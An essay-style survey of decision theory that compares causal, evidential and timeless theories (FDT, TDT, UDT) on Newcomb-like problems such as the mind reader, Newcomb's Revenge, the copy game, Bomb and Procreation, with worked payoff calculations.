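Suppose the hostile predictor classifies 99% of agents correctly. Q-agents then average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, and other agents average $1,000 + 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $991,000. No decision a Q-agent makes, in this problem or any other, will narrow the $980,000 gap unless she stops being a Q-agent. Knowing exactly how the predictor works and how often they will meet doesn't help her, because the predictor considers only how she reaches her decisions. If Q is a timeless theory, a CDT agent earns more than a timeless one on this problem, as Leong's argument requires.

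### Paying people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem

The mind reader whom Yudkowsky and Soares mention, who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, doesn't care how people think. She responds to a choice, but one that belongs to a different problem. If she and Newcomb's predictor are both right 99% of the time, the average payoffs are:

| | Newcomb's problem | Mind reader |
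|---|---|---|
| Agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 |

One-boxers gain $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and lose $980,000 with the mind reader. The gain and loss cancel out if an agent meets the mind reader about 999 times for every 1,000 times it faces Newcomb's problem. If it meets her more often, two-boxers end up richer.

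A timeless agent can avoid ending up poorer than a CDT agent. The mind reader offers her no choice, so her only decision is whether to one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem, and she can consider how it affects her payoffs in both situations. If she expects to meet two mind readers for every Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $990,000 + 2 × $10,000 = $1,010,000, and two-boxing is worth $11,000 + 2 × $990,000 = $1,991,000. An agent who chooses one policy for both situations will therefore two-box and earn as much as a CDT agent. If she expects two Newcomb's problems for every mind reader, one-boxing is worth $1,990,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,012,000, so she one-boxes and earns $978,000 more than the CDT agent.

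Gloria's argument applies to the two situations taken together, because the combined payoff depends only on the agent's decision-type at Newcomb's boxes. A one-boxer still earns less than a CDT agent on the day she meets the mind reader, but she accepts that loss because her policy gains more elsewhere.

The size of the stakes matters as much as how often each problem comes up. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a "Mini Newcomb" with stakes of $1 and $1,000, and a "Bloody Revenge" with stakes of $1 million and $1 billion, in which the billion goes to agents who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. With perfect predictors, one-boxing gains $999 in Mini Newcomb and costs $1 billion in Bloody Revenge. An FDT agent should therefore two-box in Mini Newcomb if she expects to meet Bloody Revenge more than about once for every million Mini Newcombs. The commenter concludes that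 FDT's answer to Mini Newcomb depends on which other problems the agent might face and how much each one counts. The same must be true of the full-sized Newcomb problem, where FDT recommends one-boxing on the assumption that nobody elsewhere pays enough for two-boxing to outweigh the gain.

The timeless theories don't all avoid the loss equally well. If an agent will meet both Newcomb's predictor and the mind reader, both forecasts depend on the same decision, and any timeless agent can take both into account. But suppose she will meet only one of them, the mind reader with probability ⅔ and Newcomb's predictor with probability ⅓. Once she is in front of the boxes, she knows she won't meet the mind reader. A TDT agent revises her beliefs accordingly and takes one box. Agents like her average ⅓ × $990,000 + ⅔ × $10,000, or about $336,700. A UDT agent keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand,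 takes both boxes, and averages ⅓ × $11,000 + ⅔ × $990,000, or about $663,700. A CDT agent averages the same as the UDT agent, so the TDT agent gets $327,000 less than either.

All this assumes that the agent's estimate of the frequencies is right. If the agent has never heard of the mind reader, or greatly underestimates how common the mind reader is, she will one-box and end up poorer.

### Newcomb's Revenge

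In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a case much like the mind reader against FDT. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent who learned of Newcomb's problem before the prediction would "bind" herself, by an unbreakable resolution, to take one box. He questions whether people should also bind themselves to one-boxing when they have no idea whether they will ever face the problem. Supporters of this early binding can argue that one-boxers and two-boxers fare differently only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers do better.

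Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes and options are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem. She has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she concluded that the agent would two-box there, and nothing if she concluded that the agent would one-box. Everyone takes both boxes in Revenge. If the demon has read them correctly, those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000, and those who would one-box get $1,000.

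This is the mind reader's problem with an extra $1,000 for everybody. Schwarz finds it no more far-fetched or unfair than Newcomb's problem, since in each case a demon favours people with a certain disposition. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, only Revenge is unfair, because its demon responds to a choice the agent isn't facing, but that doesn't affect Schwarz's practical point. Whether being a one-boxer makes someone richer depends on which demon they are more likely to meet, and he says we can't tell without knowing more about the world.

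Schwarz also concludes too quickly that FDT agents do worse in Revenge because they are one-boxers. One commenter suggested that an FDT agent would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem and two in Revenge. Schwarz replied that everybody takes two boxes in Revenge, and that the loss comes from being committed to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He is right about the source of the loss, but an agent who chooses her policy with both problems in view would not make that commitment if she expected Revenge to be more common.

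### Deceiving a model of the agent

According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, Revenge makes FDT fail only if somebody deceives the agent's model. The post has a being called Omicron run a simulation of the agent to learn what she would do in Newcomb's problem. The agent's decision procedure then runs twice, once in the simulation and once in the real agent. The simulated agent hears that she is in Newcomb's problem and the real one hears that she is in Revenge, so they can choose differently:

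| | Simulated agent takes one box | Simulated agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent takes one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Real agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who knows that Omicron is involved and that she might be the simulation will take both boxes in the simulation and in reality, so she gets $1,001,000. To limit her to $1,000, Omicron has to convince the simulated agent that she is really facing Newcomb's problem.

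One commenter objected that a simulation that knows it is a simulation won't be much use for predicting the real agent. The reply was that neither agent knows whether she is the simulation, though both have accurate expectations about what simulations exist. The commenter answered that the simulated agent must also know which problem the real agent is likely to be facing, or she has no reason to depart from her usual answer to Newcomb's problem.

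That answer seems right, and it limits what the post has shown. Suppose an agent correctly believes that she will meet Newcomb's problem ten times as often as Revenge, so she has good reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The demon may learn this without running a simulation, perhaps by reading what she has written about decision theory, and she then gets $1,000 in Revenge even though all her beliefs are accurate. A demon can therefore beat an FDT agent in a single round of Revenge without deceiving anyone. But to make a policy-choosing agent lose on balance, the demon has to mislead her, or a model of her, about which problems she faces.

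Deception can hurt the followers of any theory. The post reverses Revenge in "Newcomb's Apology", which gives the million to agents whose simulation one-boxes when it believes it faces Newcomb's problem. The real agent can then take both boxes, so an FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. In a simpler deception, someone tells the agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT agents all choose A and get nothing, while an agent that always does the opposite of what CDT recommends gets $10.

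### The copy game

In the copy game, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote, somebody has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. This game is harder for defenders of FDT to set aside, because nobody in it deceives the agent, inspects her algorithm or asks about another problem.

Suppose the copy faces the same problem as the player and presses one of two buttons. The player receives $1,000 for pressing the other button and nothing for pressing the same one. Once the copy has pressed a button, the payoff depends only on which button the player presses. If the copy presses left, then Fiona, a CDT agent and somebody who picks with his eyes shut would each get nothing for pressing left and $1,000 for pressing right.

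Fiona still can't win, because she and the copy apply the same procedure to the same input and so press the same button. If she had pressed right, the copy would have pressed right too, and she would have won nothing. A CDT agent who can work out which button the copy presses will press the other one and collect $1,000.

This seems to contradict the proof that no agent beats Gloria on a decision-determined problem. But the proof assumes that Gloria knows the table of payoffs, and she can't know it in her own copy game. If her copy presses left, right has the higher payoff in the table, so Gloria presses right. The copy does whatever Gloria does, though, so it can't have pressed left. The same contradiction follows if the copy presses right. An agent who always acts on the best entry in the table therefore can't know the table for a game against its own copy, so the assumption of full knowledge,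 which is an idealisation in other problems, is impossible to satisfy here.

drnickbone's post contains a version closer to Newcomb's problem. Omega, the usual name in this literature for a superhuman predictor, runs a model of a TDT agent on the very problem that the player will face. It puts a million dollars in box B if the model takes only that box. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT player reasons that her choice and the model's will match, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Any other player can work out that the model one-boxed and take both boxes, for $1,001,000. The gap grows with the contents of box A. With $900,000 in it, the TDT player still takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while others get $1,900,000.

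If the model follows CDT instead, it takes both boxes, so box B is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. A CDT player does as well as anyone in this version, while a TDT player comes last when the model follows TDT. But she still leaves with $999,000 more than the CDT player. CDT therefore does better if we rank each agent against its rivals in the same game, but TDT does better if we compare what each agent earns against its own model.

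An agent might try to get around the copy game by choosing at random. If Fiona flipped a truly random coin that the copy didn't share, she would press the winning button half the time. Another of drnickbone's problems puts TDT agents at a disadvantage even if they choose at random. Omega offers ten boxes and places a million dollars in the one that its model of the TDT agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered one if several tie. The least likely of ten options can't have a probability above one in ten, so a TDT player wins at most 10% of the time and averages at most $100,000. A different agent who can work out the model's probabilities can identify the box with the million and take it.

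Benja Fallenstein later gave the idea an exact form with "evil" decision problems, which use the formal language set out in *A primer on provability logic*. The construction works against any decision theory T that one can write in that language:

1. The problem determines what T would do when facing this same problem.
2. If the player does the same, the player gets the second-best outcome.
3. If the player does anything else, the player gets the best outcome.

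An evil problem refers to T's action, which in turn depends on the problem, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that T has a definite action. T always gets the second-best outcome, and a simple rival that takes a different action gets the best one. Evil problems are still provably extensional, because the payoff depends only on the player's action, so Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT applies to them.

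The theorem is consistent with the evil problems because it allows a different true axiom to be added for each problem. Adding an axiom to modal UDT creates a new agent, whose action no longer has to match that of the old agent the problem was built to defeat. The new agent can get the best outcome on that problem, but it has an evil problem of its own. So even when payoffs depend only on acts, no single theory in this framework does best on every problem.

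### Every theory has such an enemy

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that anyone can invent a setting that punishes a given theory, but they argue that losing in such a setting is little evidence of which theory is better for making decisions. They treat the copy game the same way. They think it would be wrong to compare Fiona with a CDT agent in a game that rewards acting differently from Fiona. Her result there should be compared with the CDT agent's result in a game that rewards acting differently from him. They admit that they have no principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. The lack of a method matters for drnickbone's boxes, because changing the model from TDT to CDT also changes the most that anyone can win.

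*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* puts the reply into numbers by giving each problem a weight and adding up the payoffs. It uses perfect predictors:

| Problem | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology, with a deceived simulation | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Someone pays CDT agents | $0 | $1,000,000 |
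| Someone pays FDT agents | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Each agent gets a total of $1,002,000 from Revenge and Apology, so these two problems cancel if they have equal weight. The last two problems also cancel if they have equal weight. That leaves Newcomb's problem, where the FDT agent gets $999,000 more.

The result depends on the equal weights, which logic alone doesn't justify. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of meeting someone who pays CDT agents, a 1% chance of meeting someone who pays FDT agents, and a 0.5% chance of facing Newcomb's problem. The expected payoff is $15,000 for FDT and $20,005 for CDT. An agent that doesn't know which kind of person is more common may have reason to weight them equally, but an agent with some information should use it. One commenter on the post asked why an artificial agent, which may meet such problems, should assume that its estimates of their frequency are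 accurate.

The mere possibility of someone who punishes timeless agents is therefore no reason to prefer CDT, because someone who punishes CDT agents is equally possible. The reply defeats that version of Leong's argument, but it doesn't address his other claim, that unfair problems may be common enough to matter. That claim depends on how common each kind of punisher is.

### Rewriting oneself

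Yudkowsky offers the parent in the Alphabetical Box an escape if she can edit her own program. She adds an exception to her usual rule of maximising expected utility. If she has to choose between two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109, she will take the one whose label comes first alphabetically, without calculating the consequences. When the time comes, she really does choose alphabetically, so the superintelligence spares her daughter. Yudkowsky doesn't think her willingness to rewrite herself reflects badly on her original algorithm, and he would think less of an algorithm that refused to change in such an emergency.

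A Q-agent can do the same by switching to CDT until the inspection is over, but only if she learns about the hostile predictor before seven o'clock. The punisher must also accept her new program. Yudkowsky stipulates that the superintelligence accepts the parent's new rule. A stricter punisher might judge the agent by last week's copy of her program, or might still count her as a timeless agent if she adopted CDT on timeless grounds. Rewriting herself would not help in either case, and some agents may be unable to do it.

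A narrow exception costs the agent nothing in other problems, but she can write one only if she knows when and where the inspection will take place. Otherwise she has to remain a CDT agent the whole time. With a punisher who is right 99% of the time, that gains her $980,000 at each inspection and costs her $979,000 in each Newcomb's problem, so converting permanently pays only if inspections are at least about as common as Newcomb's problems. The break-even point is the same as with the mind reader, but there the agent could respond by choosing differently in Newcomb's problem, while here she has to stop being a timeless agent.

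An agent can also win the copy game by rewriting its program, as long as only one of the two agents does it. If Fiona hears about the game in advance and her copy doesn't, she can switch to pressing whichever button her old program would not have pressed. If the copy is warned too, it will make the same change, and the two will press the same button again.

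## The case that payoffs are the wrong test

Both sides have so far ranked agents by what they earn. Many philosophers accept that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers taunt causal decision theorists by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answered that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrational choices she foresees, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed. He wrote that by the time a two-boxer chooses, there is no million for her to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since taking one box doesn't cause the million to appear.

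Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this answer too. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. There are three possibilities:

- If EDT condemns one-boxing, he leaves the million for predicted one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent news, so EDT recommends it.
- If EDT condemns two-boxing, he leaves the million for predicted two-boxers, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
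- If EDT ranks the options equally, he never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the options aren't equal.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so nobody can carry out the announced policy. A follower of EDT can therefore consistently deny that irrational choices ever make people predictably rich. Lewis regretted this result and called the dispute a standoff. An FDT agent can use the same reasoning if the predictor responds to her own choice in the problem she faces, but not if the predictor responds to a copy of her or to what she would do in another problem.

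James Joyce put the causal theorist's answer into a dialogue in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. A psychologist has put $1,000,000 into the account of anyone likely to refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refuses the offer and has the million, while Rachel accepts it and has only the $1,000. Rachel says the psychologist knew she wasn't the type to refuse, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits she does, but only because she wants Irene's options, and she still thinks Irene should have taken the $1,000 as well.

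Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies nothing about Irene except her choice, and that nobody should claim to be more rational than a person whose mere choice they envy. His advice is "Just do the act you envy." Rachel can answer that the advice comes too late, because she envies Irene for having been a refuser when the psychologist examined her. If Rachel refuses now, she loses $1,000 and her account balance stays the same.

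### Opportunities and choices

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* compares Irene's wealth with an advantage that has nothing to do with good decisions. In Wells's problem Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box, while Green has green eyes and always takes both. Blue usually makes $1,000,000 a month and Green usually makes $1,000. But Blue could have made $1,000 more each time by taking both boxes, and Green could not have done better. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, because they are rich only through better opportunities and still leave some money behind.

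A timeless agent can agree with Wells about Bluecomb and take both boxes there. Her eyes are the same colour whatever she decides, and a blue-eyed person who takes both boxes usually gets $1,001,000. No kind of agent reliably gets that much in Newcomb's problem. Wells tries to make the two problems more alike by supposing that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. But a timeless agent's answer then depends on what the scan detects. According to *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 LessWrong post, FDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction and the choice depend on the same function. If the property merely tends to accompany one-boxing, an FDT agent takes both boxes, as she does in Bluecomb.

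Wells still thinks payoffs are evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and people can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average and those who pay lose $2,000, so the difference reflects their choices.

He adds a predictor to this game to show that EDT fails an equal-opportunity test. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it. She turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the bill and she expects the agent to pay. In the other two cases she tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

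With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent who sees the light on regards paying for the box as good news. If the predictor expected her to pay, the light means the box holds the cheque, so paying is worth $3,000. If the predictor expected her to take the box for free, it has a one-in-three chance of holding the bill, so taking it for free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by taking the box for free. Because she would pay either way, she spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

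A timeless agent who chooses a policy also gains $1,000. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so no policy does better than looking at the light and taking the box for free whatever the light shows. Wells's test therefore counts against EDT but gives no reason to prefer CDT to UDT.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) also tries to keep some connection between wealth and rationality. The two-boxer in his dialogue concludes that long-run wealth creation, not wealth itself, is the sign of a rational agent.

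### A rational act and an advantageous disposition

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He starts from the standard view that people can be better off for being irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a demon who tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Reasoning badly would then benefit you, but it still wouldn't be rational. The post uses such cases to present Derek Parfit's objections to the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that acting on an advantageous disposition can be rational even when the act itself leaves you worse off.

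Schwarz applies the distinction to blackmail. Suppose someone can ruin you by revealing a secret, but will keep quiet if you pay $1. You know you will never be in a similar situation again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived, since avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options. He calls refusal insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

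Schwarz also points out that the ranking by payoffs depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the demand, CDT agents lose $1 and FDT agents are ruined. Over whole lifetimes, selfish FDT agents may do better because they receive fewer demands. He agrees that the second comparison matters to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build.

Even then, Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent who cares about others. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. They serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves ten years. Selfish CDT agents both confess. But if each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case, so staying silent is never worse than confessing. Similarly, a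 person who is too proud to pay has little to fear from blackmailers. Schwarz's solution helps an engineer who can choose what the agent values, but not an agent who already cares only about her own sentence.

In his LessWrong post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) proposes applying CDT's standard separately to acts, characters and rules, which he calls "global" CDT. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person she is. Rachel can likewise say that taking the $1,000 is the right act even if it is better to be someone who would refuse it.

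*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a Substack post in defence of FDT, asks how this distinction helps someone who has to decide. Suppose you learn that you will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes tomorrow. You can't bind yourself or fool the predictor, and you can bring yourself to take one box only if you judge that to be rational. Today you hope you will judge it rational, but tomorrow you will want both boxes. You are the same person on both days, and the post questions why tomorrow's view should automatically take precedence. A causal theorist would answer that tomorrow is when you choose, and by then you will know what is in the boxes.

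### Procreation

Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. An FDT agent doesn't treat his existence as settled when he compares his choices, so he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happy.

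Invented numbers help show whether the problem is fair. Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable life 10 and never being born 0. Suppose also that fathers who follow FDT do what it recommends 95% of the time, and that sons always follow their own theory. If FDT recommends having children, an FDT son's expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it recommends against having them, his expected payoff is 0.05 × 100 = 5. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT son of an FDT father has no children, so his expected payoff is 0.95 × 100 = 95.

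The CDT son does so well because his father follows a different theory. Calculated the timeless way, childlessness is worth 5 to the FDT son and 95 to the CDT son, so no single table of choices and payoffs applies to both. That puts Procreation outside the target class. Like the copy in the copy game, the father shares a decision procedure with one player but not the other.

In a fairer version, each father follows the same theory as his son. CDT fathers then have children only 5% of the time, so a CDT son can expect 5, while an FDT son can still expect 9.5. If a miserable life were worth less than about 5, the FDT son would also have no children, and the two would do equally well.

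Schwarz objects to this defence because he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have no independent standard for deciding which problems are fair. A causal theorist could equally call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. Schwarz also rejected a commenter's claim that FDT agents do better across the population, saying he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do so in Procreation. The comparison of families provides such a sense, but only if we count the people who are never born. Among the sons who exist, those who follow CDT have lives worth 100 and those who follow FDT have lives worth 10.

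The same commenter argued that nobody could be in this situation if fathers and sons always chose alike. Each man would have had children only because his own existence depended on the same choice, and a chain of such men could never have started. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that the father and son would probably choose alike.

### Bomb

The verdict in Bomb, MacAskill's main example, also depends on whether to count people who avoid the situation altogether. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, predicted that she would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If the predictor had expected her to take Left, that box would be empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in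 the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent burns to death because she takes Left, reasoning that if her algorithm had produced "Left", the simulation would have done so too and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells state much the same rule for an agent who knows the actual value of each option. MacAskill anticipates the reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and says a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

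Bomb as he describes it leaves open what the simulated agent saw. One commenter on MacAskill's post noted that if the simulation saw no bomb, a UDT agent can take Left when it looks empty and Right when she sees a bomb, so UDT gives the answer that MacAskill wants. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post of July 2026, removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent will do on seeing a bomb in Left. The two kinds of agent then fare as follows:

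| On seeing a bomb, the agent would | All agents who face the predictor | Only agents who see a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | One in a trillion trillion burns, and the rest pay nothing | All burn |
| Take Right | Nearly all pay $100 | All pay $100 and live |

FDT recommends Left only when the predictor's error rate is low enough. Let e be that error rate and D the dollar cost of burning to death. Being disposed to take Left costs e × D on average, while being disposed to take Right costs about $100. With MacAskill's error rate, Left is better unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. If the agent values her life at $10 million, she should take Right once the predictor errs more often than about once in 100,000 cases.

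Defenders of FDT say that MacAskill judges the policy by its one improbable failure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes a commenter who compares this to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* makes a similar comparison with a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and costs $10 if it lands tails. Someone who stipulates that the coin will land tails can't fairly complain that everyone who takes the bet loses. But passengers and gamblers choose before they know the outcome, whereas MacAskill's agent has already seen the bomb. The comparisons don't explain why she should ignore it.

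*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) argues that decision theory begins to turn into game theory when a predictor asks what someone would do in a situation that may never arise. In game theory, a threat works only if others expect the person making it to carry it out, even though doing so would hurt her. Similarly, being willing to take the box even if it contains a bomb keeps the bomb out. This explains why the policy is useful, but a causal theorist can agree and still call the act irrational, just as she would call it irrational to carry out a threat that had failed.

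The *Trilemma* post also tries to show that causal decision theorists can't reject FDT just because its followers sometimes burn. It adapts a case from Spencer and Wells. In one room, the agent burns to death. In the other, she chooses among three boxes. One holds a cookie, another holds many years of bliss, and the third holds a year of torment followed by death, which she considers worse than burning. After she enters the room with the boxes, a reliable predictor puts the torment in whichever of the two non-cookie boxes he expects her to take and the bliss in the other. If he expects her to take the cookie, he places the bliss and torment in those two boxes at random.

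A CDT agent at the boxes treats their contents as fixed, so she must think at least one of the two uncertain boxes has an even chance or better of containing bliss. She prefers that chance to a cookie, so she takes the box and almost always finds torment. Because she foresees this when choosing a room, she chooses to burn, even though she could have entered the other room and taken the cookie.

This is a serious problem for CDT but not for everyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs. In Spencer and Wells's original version, an envelope holds $40, and a predictor who tries to frustrate the agent divides $100 between two boxes. They say she should take the envelope, though CDT recommends one of the boxes. They still defend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, on other grounds. Another way out is Gauthier's view, as the *Trilemma* post reports it, that it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping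 it would leave you worse off than never having made it. He would therefore take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem but pay the $100 in Bomb.

### Choosing whom to compare

MacAskill argues that the claim that FDT gets the most utility has no single meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare how well agents do over their lives, sometimes the average result of facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes results on fair problems only. They even count payoffs in possible worlds the agent knows she isn't in.

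The lifetime comparison tests which decision procedure is best to have, but MacAskill understands CDT and EDT as standards for judging acts. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world and in practice would probably be a set of rough rules of thumb, because no human brain could do the calculations any of the three theories requires.

MacAskill argues that restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't settle the matter either, since each theory has its own account of expected utility. Schwarz finds a similar circularity in one defence of EDT. He says the "why ain't you rich?" argument already assumes EDT if we evaluate decision rules by their expected payoff conditional on the act.

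Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the timeless theories, answered in a comment on MacAskill's post that UDT gets the most utility by a precise standard, the expected value of its policy under the agent's prior. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should judge agents over all the cases the construction can produce. In Bomb, an agent willing to take Left finds it empty in the vast majority of those cases.

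MacAskill objected to this standard with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argued that if you went by your prior, you would still choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to like. If you start out 70% confident that you will prefer avocado, always choosing it has a 70% chance of getting you the better sandwich, while choosing after you taste both is certain to. Here, UDT gives the same answer as updating on the evidence. The two differ in Bomb because the predictor responds to what the agent would do after seeing the evidence.

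Demski's reply makes the claim about utility precise without giving causal theorists a reason to accept his standard. They agree that willingness to take Left has the higher expected value before the prediction, but deny that this value should guide an agent who can already see the bomb.

On their view, losing to a CDT agent in the copy game, which is outside the target class, no more refutes FDT than winning the million in Newcomb's problem, which is inside it, supports FDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, notes that for almost any two theories, one can find cases where either does better on average. When people defend FDT by its payoffs, Schwarz and MacAskill can still reply with cases where FDT agents fare badly. Both also accept that it makes sense to ask which disposition an engineer should build into an agent, and for that question losses outside the class count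 as much as gains inside it.

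## When being predictable pays, and when it costs

In a footnote to his original statement of Newcomb's problem, Nozick says that the predictor leaves the opaque box, box B, empty if he expects the agent to leave the decision to chance, for instance by tossing a coin or by waiting to see whether the next object they notice is blue. Yudkowsky points out that this makes the original problem not decision-determined, because an agent who takes only box B finds a million dollars if they chose it after thinking it over, but nothing if they chose it by tossing a coin.

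Nozick's footnote prevents agents from gaining by randomizing. If the predictor filled box B whenever he thought one-boxing was more likely, an agent could use a chance device that tells her to take one box 51% of the time and both boxes 49% of the time. Box B would always be full, so she would average $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490, which is $490 more than a reliable one-boxer gets. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves box B empty for an agent who randomizes, so she averages only $490. Yudkowsky doesn't need the footnote because he assumes that the predictor forecasts everyone equally well, either because the agent has no coin or because the predictor can physically model how it will land.

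Nozick's rule costs a timeless agent money only if she can't avoid deciding at random. Suppose we treat tossing a fair coin as a third option beside one-boxing and two-boxing. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing pays $1,000,000, two-boxing pays $1,000 and tossing the coin pays $500 on average. Everyone who picks the same option has the same expected payoff, so the argument about Gloria applies again, and a timeless agent takes one box.

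### Simulators that favour predictable agents

Leong raises the more general possibility that an agent will sometimes want to be predictable to simulators. In the simplest case, a simulator asks each person to press one of two buttons and pays $1,000 if it correctly predicted which one. Someone who always presses the left button, and whom the simulator predicts correctly 99% of the time, averages $990. Someone who decides by tossing a coin averages $500. Neither button pays more than the other, so the agent can increase its average only by being easier to predict.

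A harsher simulator would eliminate anyone it can't forecast. Leong says only that he can imagine agents that wish to do this. He doesn't say why they would, how they would test anyone or how common they would be, so a worked example has to supply a motive, such as fear. Suppose that when the simulator leaves a stranger alone, it gains 10 if the stranger is peaceful and loses 100 if the stranger attacks. Leaving strangers alone is then the better choice only if fewer than about 9% of them attack. If 15% do, the simulator expects to lose 6.5 by sparing someone it can't forecast, so it eliminates her even if she is peaceful.

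A simulator with this motive acts on a forecast when it has one and on how strangers usually behave when it doesn't. It doesn't object to unpredictability itself. Many people decide this way with much less at stake, including the driver in Parfit's story of the stranded traveller.

### A driver who can't read the traveller

Yudkowsky's driver spends $20 in the hope of getting $100, so he needs the traveller to be more than 20% likely to pay. Suppose he knows that 10% of travellers pay. He first meets a woman who follows the simple rule of keeping every promise. He can see this and thinks she is 95% likely to pay, so he expects to make $75 and picks her up.

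Further on he meets a woman who has thought hard about decision theory and would also pay. But he can't follow her explanation, and her face tells him nothing. He falls back on the 10%, expects to lose $10 and drives on. If a rescue is worth $1,000,000 to a traveller, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the possible results are:

| | Driver can read her | Driver can't read her, and 10% of travellers pay | Driver can't read her, and 30% of travellers pay |
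|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | $999,900 | $0 | $999,900 |
| She would refuse | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

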